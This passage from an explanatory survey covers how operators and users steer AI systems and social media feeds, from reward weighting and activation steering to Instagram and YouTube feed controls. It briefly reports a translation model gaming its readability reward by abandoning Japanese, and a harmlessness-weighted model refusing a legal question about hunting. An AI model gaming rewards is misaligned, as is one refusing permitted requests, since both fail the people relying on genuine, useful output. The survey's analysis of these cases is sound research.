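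Training also requires choosing which weights to use. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humour and helpfulness, where extreme weights worked better. MAESTRO therefore draws more often from the weights at which the model currently scores worst. It ranked first on all three pairs of criteria that Lee and colleagues tested, by a standard measure of how well a method covers the possible trade-offs.

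In one example, the prompt was a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, bears and others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. An operator who wanted a harmless answer might well have preferred the second answer, since hunting with a licence is legal. But the weight applies to whatever the reward model measures, and a refusal presumably scores well.

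The comparison between methods also relies on reward models. When Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but one rival method's scores fell sharply, apparently because it had been optimized for particular reward models.

Equal weights also do not guarantee equal influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analysed a common training method in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and learns from how far each one's total reward lies above or below the group's average. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward i and this training signal is

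σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the total. Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1 and harmlessness scores have one of 5. The total then has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The model learns almost entirely from harmlessness, although the developer gave both criteria the same weight. Rankings show the same mismatch between weight and influence.

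Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese. They rewarded accuracy and readability, and the readability scores varied more. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, returning simplified English that scored 0.99 out of 1 for readability. The remedy is to divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. With this change, an AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained version's in 68.8 percent of cases, compared with 35.6 percent under the ordinary method.

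MAESTRO makes a similar correction when choosing which weights to train with, but it trains the model on unadjusted rewards. A setting of "50% harmless" may therefore give harmlessness more or less than half the influence.

*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) removes the setting and predicts suitable weights from each prompt. It reports better results than methods with fixed weights. However, an operator who needs consistent priorities would have to check how much the predicted weights change between prompts.

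### Mixing the parameters of several models

An older shortcut comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. The developer makes one copy of a pre-trained model for each criterion and trains each copy on its own reward. To set a trade-off, the program averages the copies, parameter by parameter:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ might be the parameters of a model trained to write complete summaries, θ₂ those of a model trained to write factually accurate ones, and λ the share of θ₁ in the mixture. The operator can change λ without further training, and the result is a single model that runs as fast as either original.

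Averaging generally fails for networks trained separately from scratch. Rame and colleagues rely on the copies' shared starting point to keep their parameters close together. Their first working hypothesis is that a mixture earns at least as much of each reward as the same weighted average of the original models' rewards. The second is that the mixtures cover every Pareto-optimal trade-off the training procedure could reach. Rame and colleagues prove that both hold approximately in a simplified case, and otherwise support them with experiments.

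Rame and colleagues derive a lemma from the second hypothesis. If a user's preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards, some value of λ gives the best model for that user, but the lemma does not determine which value. Suppose a model has only one parameter, the reward for completeness peaks at 0, the reward for accuracy peaks at 10, and each falls with the square of the distance from its peak. For a user who weights both equally, the best parameter is 5, an equal mixture of the two models. If the completeness reward fell four times as steeply, the best parameter would be 2, a mixture of 80 percent of the completeness model and 20 percent of the accuracy model. An operator who set λ to 0.5 to express equal weights would then get a worse model than the method could provide. Rame and colleagues found that using the user's weight as λ worked in a test on image captions, and they suggest trying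 several values on sample data as an alternative.

They also compared mixtures of LLaMA-7B models with models trained directly on weighted rewards, measuring how far the results of each fell short of an ideal point. The mixtures did slightly worse on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

In the newer comparison by Lee and colleagues, MAESTRO matched or beat the mixtures at about half the cost. Bone Soups, a refinement of the mixtures, trains the original models on uneven combinations of the rewards, such as 70 to 30, instead of on one reward each. It did about as well as MAESTRO on humour and helpfulness, but its results depended on which combination was used. The table gives the cost of training for harmlessness and helpfulness.

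| Method | Models to store | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each of 11 settings | 11 | 101.9 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.8 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 9.0 |

### Changing the calculation while the model writes

Multi-objective decoding keeps the specialized models separate and combines their predictions for each token. Suppose a model trained for helpfulness gives a probability of 0.8 to starting its reply with "Sure" and 0.2 to "Sorry", while one trained for harmlessness gives 0.1 and 0.9. The program takes a weighted average of the logarithms of these probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. At equal weights, "Sure" gets a probability of 0.4, and it becomes more likely than "Sorry" once the weight on helpfulness passes 0.61. The operator can change the weights at any time, but every model has to run for every token, and all of them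 must use the same vocabulary.

Activation steering requires only one model. A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers. Researchers record these numbers when the model responds normally and when it plays, say, an advocate of social justice. The average difference between the two sets is a direction. Adding a multiple of it while the model writes shifts the answers toward social justice.

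Because the directions for different values overlap, adding one also adds some of the others. Suppose the directions for social justice and economics each have length 1, and their inner product, which measures their overlap, is 0.7. An operator who asks for one unit of social justice also gets 0.7 units of economics. Pan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the requested amounts by the inverse of the matrix of inner products. In this example, the program adds 1.96 units of the social justice direction and subtracts 1.37 units of the economics direction, which leaves one unit of social justice and no economics.

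The test of the correction used 200 climate questions. An AI judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and decided which emphasized a given value more. The net effect is the steered answers' win rate on the requested value minus their average win rate on the other three values.

| Steering | Requested value | Other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
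| With correction | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |

A win rate of 50 percent means that steering made no difference. The correction barely increased the emphasis on the requested value. Most of the improvement came from pushing the other values' win rates below 50 percent. Pan and colleagues count this as a success, but an operator who wanted more emphasis on social justice and no other change would call it a side effect.

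A plain instruction to emphasize the value had a net effect of 16.9 percent, about the same as corrected steering, and combining the two raised the effect to 27.7 percent. On a larger Llama model, corrected steering had an effect of only 3.4 to 6.0 percent, depending on the method used to extract the directions.

The correction protects only the values whose directions the operator includes. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains why some overlap is unavoidable. A space with d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, so if a model represents more than d independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Steering may also affect abilities unrelated to the criteria. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing each model with and without steering on fluency, knowledge, mathematics,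 instruction following and safety.

### Measuring steering error and side effects

Judgments about emphasis cannot tell an operator whether a text changed by the right amount. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat each text as a point whose coordinates are its scores on several criteria, scaled from 0 to 1. If z₀ is the original text, z* the requested result and ẑ the actual result, then

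steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Chang and colleagues split the error into a part along the requested direction, from z₀ to z*, and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (error at right angles to it) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot the requested change to the text, as a share of that requested change. Orthogonality measures the changes the operator did not ask for, as a share of the actual change.

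Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the operator asks to raise difficulty to 0.7 without changing formality. The table compares three possible results.

| Difficulty and formality of the result | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 (an exact copy) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

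The first result raises difficulty by 0.3 instead of 0.4, and formality also rises by 0.3. An orthogonality of 0.71 therefore means the unwanted change is as large as the progress toward the goal. The second result overshoots the target but has no side effects. The copy has no side effects either, so low orthogonality is of little use unless the model also makes the requested change.

The main test used 64 texts, from sources such as news articles and novels, with 32 goals for each, making 2,048 text-goal pairs. Fixed formulas measured four criteria: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each goal was to change three of them and keep the fourth constant. The prompts said "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. The researchers sorted the requests and results into matching bands, so that the vagueness of these words would not lower the models' scores.

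Llama-3.3-70B's median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked a random level for each criterion. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Llama's median orthogonality was 0.718, so its side effects were typically about as large as its progress toward the goal. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects hardly shrank.

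The models seem to link some criteria, such as difficulty and formality. When prompted for a harder and less formal text, or an easier and more formal one, the Llama model had a median error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 when the two criteria were supposed to move in the same direction. Hard texts are often formal, but the formulas allow either score to change without the other.

The newest of these models date from the first half of 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. The more recent studies by Pan and Lee do not show this either, because they measure other things and use small models that are even older. The formulas are also crude. For example, the one for reading difficulty depends on the length of words and sentences, so a text can score as harder without being harder to follow.

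### Attempts to reduce side effects

Chang and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama-3.1-8B. Better prompts mostly helped the model make the right amount of change. When the researchers removed the request not to change anything else and added specific advice on how to make the edit, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects remained severe under every prompt.

Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts, this small model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt. Each further doubling of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031. The model can evidently produce better rewrites but rarely does, and an operator can identify them only if the criteria can be measured.

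The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, penalizing it for steering error. Each request changed either difficulty or formality and left the other alone. The table gives the averages on texts the model had not seen in training.

| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
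| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training made the model much better at making the requested change but did not reduce its side effects. The comparison makes the untrained model look better than it is, because in 13 percent of cases it returned the text unchanged and so had no side effects.

Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both criteria. Before training, average orthogonality was 0.114 higher when the criteria had to move in opposite directions than when they had to move together. After training, the gap was 0.005, which the researchers interpret as better independent control of each criterion. But the gap closed mainly because the model got worse at the easier, same-direction requests, where orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322. On opposite-direction requests, it fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

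### Medical triage with a target profile

A language model can also recommend an action instead of rewriting a text. DARPA (2022), the US military's research agency, announced In the Moment, a program to measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision makers when there is no agreed right answer. Its first subject was battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first.

The program describes decision makers by attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues list four in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Merit focus is how much a person bases patients' priority on their moral responsibility for the situation, and affiliation focus is how much the person favours their own unit. The other two are concern for personal safety and willingness to search for more casualties instead of staying with current patients.

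Operators can set an attribute through the prompt. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a high or low level of an attribute to the model and asks it to choose. Because answers vary between runs, the method samples several answers for the requested level and uses several for the opposite level as negative examples. *ALIGN* (2025) provides an interface for this kind of prompting, where users can select a scenario, a model and a target, and compare the decisions of differently configured systems.

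In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the operator sets a target between 0 and 1 for each attribute. The language model scores every option on every attribute, and a formula picks the option whose scores are closest to the targets. Suppose treating patient A first scores 0.9 for merit focus and 0.4 for affiliation focus, while treating patient B first scores 0.4 and 0.1. If the operator's targets are 0.8 and 0.2, the formula picks A, whose distance is 0.22 against 0.41 for B. If the operator lowers the target for merit focus to 0.3, the formula picks B, whose distance is 0.14 against 0.63 for A.

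This makes the edit almost as direct as in a ranking tool. The model doesn't have to score the options again when the target changes, and an operator who dislikes a recommendation can check whether the scores or the target produced it. The formula picks the option closest to the target, as goal programming does. This suits attributes like these because someone who sets merit focus to 0.3 does not want as much of it as possible. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a similar division in the company's system for DARPA, where a language model scores the options and a regression step makes the recommendation.

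*Steerable Pluralism* defines accuracy as the percentage of cases in which the system picks the option whose labelled attributes are closest to the target. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, presents a quantitative alignment score for establishing appropriate trust in such systems. McVay and colleagues tested the link between alignment and trust with 64 military medical personnel. They first measured each participant's attributes with a set of triage decisions, then showed participants decisions from an AI system set to a profile like their own, one set to a very different profile, and one with no target.

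Participants trusted a system more when its decisions matched theirs, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.23, so alignment accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either the aligned system or the one with no target, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. Both options were AI systems, so this result does not show how often medics would rather decide for themselves. A high alignment score also does not show whether the profile is a good one. A system that accurately copies a medic's favouritism toward their own unit would score as well as one that accurately copies a medic's impartiality.

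The program has since moved beyond triage. It supported *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), and its second phase deals with cybersecurity, where the attributes include confidentiality and availability. According to Kitware, DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate to AI from 60 to 85 percent.

### Personality settings in consumer chatbots

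Consumer chatbots offer a much simpler kind of control. In December 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users adjust warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and the use of headers and lists, about a month after adding styles such as Professional and Candid, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can set each of the four controls to More, Default or Less.

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that reducing warmth should make the tone more neutral without changing how long or complete responses are. However, OpenAI's own examples also differ in content. In the examples of job interview tips, the neutral version recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, while the warm version mentions neither. The examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often content changes in actual use.

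OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* lists saved memories and requests made during a conversation among the instructions that can override a style. It also notes that a style does not change ChatGPT's abilities or safety rules, and may not carry over to emails or code the user asks for.

The styles can still affect advice, although the menu presents them as a choice of "Base style and tone". OpenAI describes Candid as pointing out risks, gaps and trade-offs, and Efficient as giving a direct answer followed by concise reasoning. A user deciding whether to accept a job offer might therefore hear about a risk under one style and not the other.

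## Feed controls: felt control and actual control

A ChatGPT user who changes the style of its answers can ask the same question again and compare. The effect of an edit is harder to see in a social media feed, because the platform picks a few dozen posts from a huge and changing supply and the user never sees the rest. If someone asks for less politics and finds two political posts the next day, the control may have failed, or it may have kept out ten others. People may therefore feel in control of a feed when their requests have no effect, or give up on a control that works.

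Most feeds rank posts by predicting how each user will react. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes the process for short videos on Facebook. A lightweight model first narrows the supply to roughly 10 to 100 videos. Other models then score these videos by predicting how relevant and valuable the user will find them, and the system sorts them by score. Platforms usually base these predictions on engagement, such as clicks, likes and shares, so users influence the ranking mainly through their behaviour.

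### Ranking posts by values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a feed that users steer by saying which values they want to see. It uses 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including achievement, tradition, caring and humility. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

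The language model GPT-4o scores each post on every value, from 0 (does not support the value) to 6 (strongly expresses it). The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). The program then sorts the posts by the weighted sum of their scores and keeps tied posts in the platform's order. Unlike the weights in the shelter example, these can be negative and need not add up to 1.

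In one of the researchers' example posts, someone explains how they rose to vice president at Amazon. GPT-4o scored it 6 for achievement, 3 for dominance, 2 for reputation and 2 for humility. It also detected four other values in the post. Imagine two users, Ana and Ben, who both give those four a weight of 0. Ana sets achievement to 1, dominance to 0.5 and humility to −0.5, so the post scores 6 + 1.5 − 1 = 6.5. Ben is tired of boasting, so he sets humility to 1, achievement to −0.75 and reputation to −0.5. For him, the same post scores 2 − 4.5 − 1 = −3.5. The table adds two more of the researchers' examples.

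| Post | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| A promotion at Amazon | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| A tour of Tesla's new computing cluster | 5 | −3.75 |
| A rumour about Kamala Harris's choice of running mate | 0 | −0.5 |

Ana sees the promotion first and the rumour last. Ben sees the rumour first because it contains no achievement and hardly any concern for reputation, even though GPT-4o found no humility in it. Negative weights favour posts that express few values, so a user who mostly turns values down may get a feed of posts they never asked for.

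The researchers checked the scores against human ratings of about 4,500 posts. GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while one person's ratings differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. The model is about as accurate as a single human rater, but an error of one point is large when most posts score 0 on any given value. The model also scores only the content of a post, and readers may see different values in it if they know who wrote it.

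### Whether people recognize the feed they asked for

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the system on posts from participants' own feeds on Twitter (now X). In the first experiment, 141 people answered a questionnaire about their values. For each person, the system then ranked up to about 270 posts by one of their strongest values, with that value's weight set to 1 and all the others to 0. Participants saw the top 20 posts next to the top 20 in Twitter's own order, without labels, and picked the feed with more content reflecting that value. Each person did this four times, with a different value and a new set of posts each time.

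Participants picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they could not tell which feed it was, they recognized it in about 52 percent of trials and guessed correctly in another 24 percent. The results varied widely by value.

| Value | People who judged it | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 4 | 100% |
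| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Universal concern (equality and justice for all) | 55 | 89.1% |
| Self-directed thoughts | 84 | 72.6% |
| Self-directed actions | 71 | 62.0% |
| Interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) | 17 | 47.1% |

The highest and lowest figures come from few people, and the one for dominance comes from only four. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some values are harder to understand than others. They also point out that Twitter's ranking may already favour values such as novelty and independence, in which case ranking by them would change the feed less. A low figure can therefore mean either that the system failed or that the user's feed already contained plenty of what they wanted.

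In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched the feed change. Each person could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. Participants then tried to pick out their own feed in four new pairs. Those who had moved one slider succeeded in 72.6 percent of trials, compared with 61.5 percent for those who had moved more than one. Corrected for guessing, the drop is steeper, from about 45 percent of trials to 23 percent. Beyond that first drop, recognition did not fall significantly as people moved more sliders.

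The choice of comparison also affected how often people recognized their own feed. In a smaller check with 69 people, the alternative was a random shuffle of the same posts instead of Twitter's ranking. People who could move all 19 sliders recognized their feed 69.4 percent of the time, up from 61.0 percent against Twitter's ranking, probably because that ranking already reflected some of what they had asked for.

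Participants identified the feed that matched their weights, and earned a small bonus if they got all four pairs right, but they were not asked which feed they would rather read. A person could recognize the "caring" feed by its twenty charity appeals and still prefer the other one. In the film study by Dokoupil and colleagues, people rated the list that followed their weights lower than the list that ignored them.

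The researchers also compared the order of posts before and after re-ranking for the 47 people who could move every slider. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. The average was 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see, but a random shuffle would also give a figure near 0. The sliders changed the feed a great deal, but tau does not measure whether they improved it.

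The weights the 47 people chose are somewhat better evidence. They tended to match their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39, and the participants also tended to turn compatible values up together. So the settings were not arbitrary, though with a correlation of that size, other motives could also have had a large influence.

Thirteen other people revealed some of those motives by thinking aloud while they used the sliders. One turned up achievement to get posts about AI. Another cared about nature but turned it down, because they expected Twitter users to respond to posts about it by amplifying the worst of the discussion. Both used the sliders sensibly, but neither setting showed how much the person valued achievement or nature, so their personal values would have been the wrong standard for scoring their feeds in an experiment.

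### A library of 78 values

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, offered users a much longer list. They collected 145 values from six sources, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a study of what Reddit communities value. They dropped values that a single post cannot express, such as diversity of content, and merged those that usually appeared in the same posts. This left 78, from "Wisdom" and "Equality" to "Adding humor" and "Spam, Reposts, Bots".

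The software is a browser extension that gathers about 70 posts from the user's Twitter feed. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each post 0, 1 or 2 on every value the user has selected, and the extension sorts the posts by the same kind of sum. This takes five to ten seconds. Like the 19-value system, the extension can only reorder posts that Twitter has already selected.

Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people who tried one of the six lists and then the full library. Ten preferred the library, but everyone used it second, after some practice. In a larger experiment, 257 people had either the library or a single list for ten minutes. People with a single list made 84 requests for missing values, and 55 of these had a counterpart in the library. The rest included "great wealth accumulation" and "queerness".

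The length of the list also affected the weights. People with only a short list containing "Equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those with the library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more options can replace a broad value with more precise ones, such as tolerance or compassion. That is plausible, but people may also have spread limited attention over more sliders. The same uncertainty arises when an analyst splits one criterion into several.

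People who had the library set weights on about 38 values each, almost half of the total. Recognition dropped at a far smaller number in the experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, and the larger experiment did not test whether people could still recognize the result. A longer list makes users more likely to find the criterion they have in mind, but it may also leave them less able to tell whether any one setting had an effect.

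### What the platforms offer

The platforms' own controls mostly let users adjust topics. In December 2025, Meta introduced Your Algorithm for Reels, Instagram's short videos. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Enables More User Control Over Reels Feed*, the feature lists topics it predicts the user is interested in, with example videos for some of them. Users can add or remove topics and name ones they never want to see.

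Instagram says language models made this possible. Its recommendation system places similar items close together, so a photo of an actor's outfit is near a video about menswear by the actor's stylist. The system used to represent these positions only as numbers. Language models can now describe a cluster of items in words, such as "men's fashion", which a user can read and edit.

Meta extended the feature to Instagram's main feed and Explore page in June 2026 and to Facebook in October. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook users add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. According to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*, users describe what they want in their own words, and Meta says that recommendations change in real time. Users can also mark individual posts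 as interesting or not, and Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked.

A written request is only one influence on what the feed shows. Meta's *User Control* explains that its recommendation systems take "Interested" and "Not interested" into account, but it does not promise that they will follow them. In Your Algorithm, users add and remove topics from a list based on their recent activity, instead of setting weights, and the platform keeps personalizing the feed from what they do. Someone who removes celebrity gossip but still stops to watch it cannot tell from the list which signal will count for more.

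The platform also decides which requests to accept. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter tried to add "ads" to the topics to see less of, and got an error message that suggested trying another topic. Instagram accepted "sponsored content" and "AI", but the reporter expected "AI" to affect videos about AI, not videos made with it. A list of topics has no obvious place for criteria other than subject, such as how a video was made or how angry it is. Instagram describes topics as only a start.

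The reporter also added "snowboarding". Soon afterwards, the first clip in Reels was labelled "snowboarding" but showed freestyle skiing. A user who checked only the label would have concluded that the request had worked, and someone who wanted any winter sport might have been happy with the clip. Testing whether a control works requires comparing the posts themselves with what would have appeared without the request.

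### Audits of feed controls

The best-known attempt at that comparison concerns older YouTube buttons. For *Does This Button Work?*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) recruited 22,722 people who installed a browser extension. For most of them, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. It randomly assigned people to groups that differed in which signal the button sent to YouTube, including one group in which it sent none.

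The researchers then counted how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected. Human raters judged how similar thousands of video pairs were, and a model trained on these judgments rated the rest. The group whose button sent YouTube no feedback showed how many unwanted videos would have appeared anyway.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
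|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Every control had some effect, but even the strongest let through more than half of the unwanted videos. YouTube objected that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. The objection has some force, since a person who rejects one video about knee surgery may be tired of that video, that channel or the whole subject, and pressing the button does not show which. Mozilla's measure assumes that people want fewer similar videos. Most people who press "Not interested" probably do, but the figures partly reflect a disagreement about what the button means.

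Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result with simulated users. Each simulated user first watched many videos on one topic, which filled its homepage with more of them. It then repeatedly used a single method to remove them. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the topic's videos from the homepage on average, but it had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

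The two studies measured different situations. The simulated users had a short history with one interest, pressed the button repeatedly, and never watched another video on the topic out of curiosity. Mozilla's volunteers had years of history and kept using YouTube as usual. The 88 percent is roughly what the button can do for a persistent user with a simple history, while the 11 percent is closer to what it did for ordinary people in 2022. Neither figure applies to Your Algorithm, which is newer and belongs to another company.

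Many people also don't know the controls exist. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, and 44 percent did not know about the "Not interested" button. Those who did rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. Some of the people Kolluri and colleagues interviewed had used such buttons on social media and found that the effect did not last.

### Satisfaction with controls that do nothing

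Asking users whether they are satisfied with the feed is a simpler way to evaluate a control, but it can mislead. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a feed with a slider for adjusting the popularity of the posts. For some, the slider worked, and for others it was a "placebo" that rearranged the posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked.

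When the feed did not match their expectations, people often blamed themselves instead of the slider, even when it was random. The study also found that the real controls on social media had little effect on users' satisfaction. Users relied more on their own tricks, such as scrolling quickly past what they did not want.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated part of the experiment with 762 people, recruited from a panel that represents the adult population of the United States. Vaccaro was one of the researchers. Each participant browsed a feed of tweets for 60 seconds and then rated their satisfaction and their feeling of control. The researchers wanted to know why a placebo might work, so they tested four explanations:

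- People expect a slider to improve the feed, and this expectation colours their judgment.
- Clicking on something and seeing a change is satisfying in itself.
- People like having a control available, even if they never use it.
- A random order is more varied than the usual one, so the "placebo" really improves the feed.

Some participants had a working slider and some had a placebo. Others had a button that swapped the first two threads, so clicking it hardly changed the feed. The rest had no control, and half of them saw the posts in random order.

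The differences were small. The largest gap in average satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points when rescaled to a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the original study. That gap was between the working slider and a random feed with no control, so it does not measure the placebo effect. Only about 30 percent of the people who had a slider used it, which dilutes the average. Even if the whole gap came from the people who used the working slider, it would be about 0.4 points per user.

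People who used a slider, whether or not it worked, were probably slightly more satisfied than those who did not. The swap button and the random order had no noticeable effect, and having an unused slider on the screen did not raise satisfaction. This pattern fits the first explanation best, although the researchers did not measure expectations directly, because asking about them can change them. Participants also chose whether to use the slider. The researchers adjusted for some differences between users and non-users, such as familiarity with social media, but others may remain.

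Feeling in control was a poor guide to having control. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using the placebo made people about 1.5 times as likely to give a high rating for feeling in control, an increase from 8 to 12 percent, and that using the working slider made them about 1.3 times as likely. The estimates overlap too much for the difference to mean much, but the ratings don't show that people could tell the real control from the fake one.

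To find out why the two studies disagree about the size of the effect, Hsu and colleagues ran follow-up experiments with people who used their own Twitter feeds, as in the original study. They again found no difference in average satisfaction between the working slider and no slider. One remaining possible explanation is that Vaccaro's participants saw ten posts at a time and could see more by moving the slider, even when it chose posts at random, whereas Hsu's participants could keep scrolling. If so, the original placebo slider was partly useful because it let people see more posts, even though it didn't do what its label said.

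A platform would therefore gain less from a fake control than the first study suggested, at least over 60 seconds. Even a small placebo effect would still be a problem for researchers, because a real control may also have a small effect on satisfaction, and a survey without a placebo group cannot separate the two.

### Willingness to use an algorithm that can be changed

Forecasting experiments show that a little control can also make people more willing to use an algorithm. Many people stop using an algorithm after they see it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had people predict how well students had done on a standardized test. Participants could earn money for accuracy and had to choose between using their own predictions and a statistical model's. The researchers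 told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

When participants could not change the model's predictions, 32 percent chose to use it, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points. In a second experiment, about 70 percent chose the model whether they could adjust its predictions by up to 10, 5 or only 2 points, compared with 47 percent when they could not change them. Two points is tiny next to a typical error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some influence without caring much how large it was.

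Participants who could modify the model used it more, and because it predicted better than they did, their predictions were more accurate. Letting people make small adjustments may be a good way to get them to accept useful advice. But people's willingness to use a system is weak evidence that the control does what they want, since about as many people chose the model when the control had almost no effect as when it had five times the range.

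The participants in that study changed the model's answers. An operator who edits criteria changes how a system reaches its answers, which may affect people's willingness to use it differently. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared the two kinds of control. They mostly confirmed that people are more willing to use a model whose predictions they can adjust, although the results did not replicate equally well in every sample. Letting people choose the type of algorithm also increased willingness, but letting them choose which factors the model considered did not. Combining control over the process with control over the predictions worked no better than control over the predictions alone.

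Choosing the factors is the closest of these to adding or removing a criterion. Participants were asked to make accurate predictions and had no personal stake in which factors the model used, so the result does not show that people are indifferent to criteria. In a feed or a choice of shelter, the criteria express what the person wants. Still, the result gives designers a reason to doubt that people will trust a recommender more just because they can edit its criteria.

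### Measuring whether a feed follows its user's intent

A feed control matches what people intend only if the edit changes the posts in the requested direction and the person wants the result. Researchers need separate evidence for each condition.

Evidence that a control changed the feed has to come from the posts in it. Mozilla's design is a good model, because the group whose button sent nothing shows what would have happened without the request. Suppose a platform gives 1,000 people a control for reducing politics but secretly ignores the setting for half of them. If political posts start at 20 percent of the feed in both groups, then fall to 19 percent where the setting is ignored and 8 percent where it is applied, the control accounts for 11 points of the reduction. Researchers would also need to count other kinds of posts, because the control might remove local news along with national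 politics, and a count of political posts would miss that.

Recognition is indirect evidence of the same thing, because if people can pick out the feed that follows their settings without seeing labels, the settings must have made a visible difference in roughly the direction they expected. But failure to recognize that feed does not prove that nothing changed, especially when the original feed already resembled the request. A low Kendall's tau is weaker evidence because it shows only that the order changed.

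The most direct test of the second part is a blind choice. The person sees one feed that follows their settings and one that does not, without knowing which is which, and picks the one they prefer. Satisfaction ratings can help if people with a placebo control give them too. Without that comparison, high ratings may reflect the appeal of having a slider, and so may a person's willingness to use the system. A choice made after one minute is also weak evidence about a request such as "less celebrity gossip", which someone may make because they regret the hours they spend on it. They might pick the gossip in a quick comparison but be glad a month later that it is gone.

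None of the feed experiments described here combines the two kinds of evidence. Mozilla measured the change in recommendations but did not ask people to choose blindly between the results. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used blind comparisons but asked people to recognize their own feed. They could also have measured preference by asking which feed in each pair the person would like to keep. If people recognized their own feed but chose the other, the sliders would have worked as designed, and the researchers would have to find out whether the slider weights or the choice came closer to what those people wanted.

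## How edits make recommendations inconsistent

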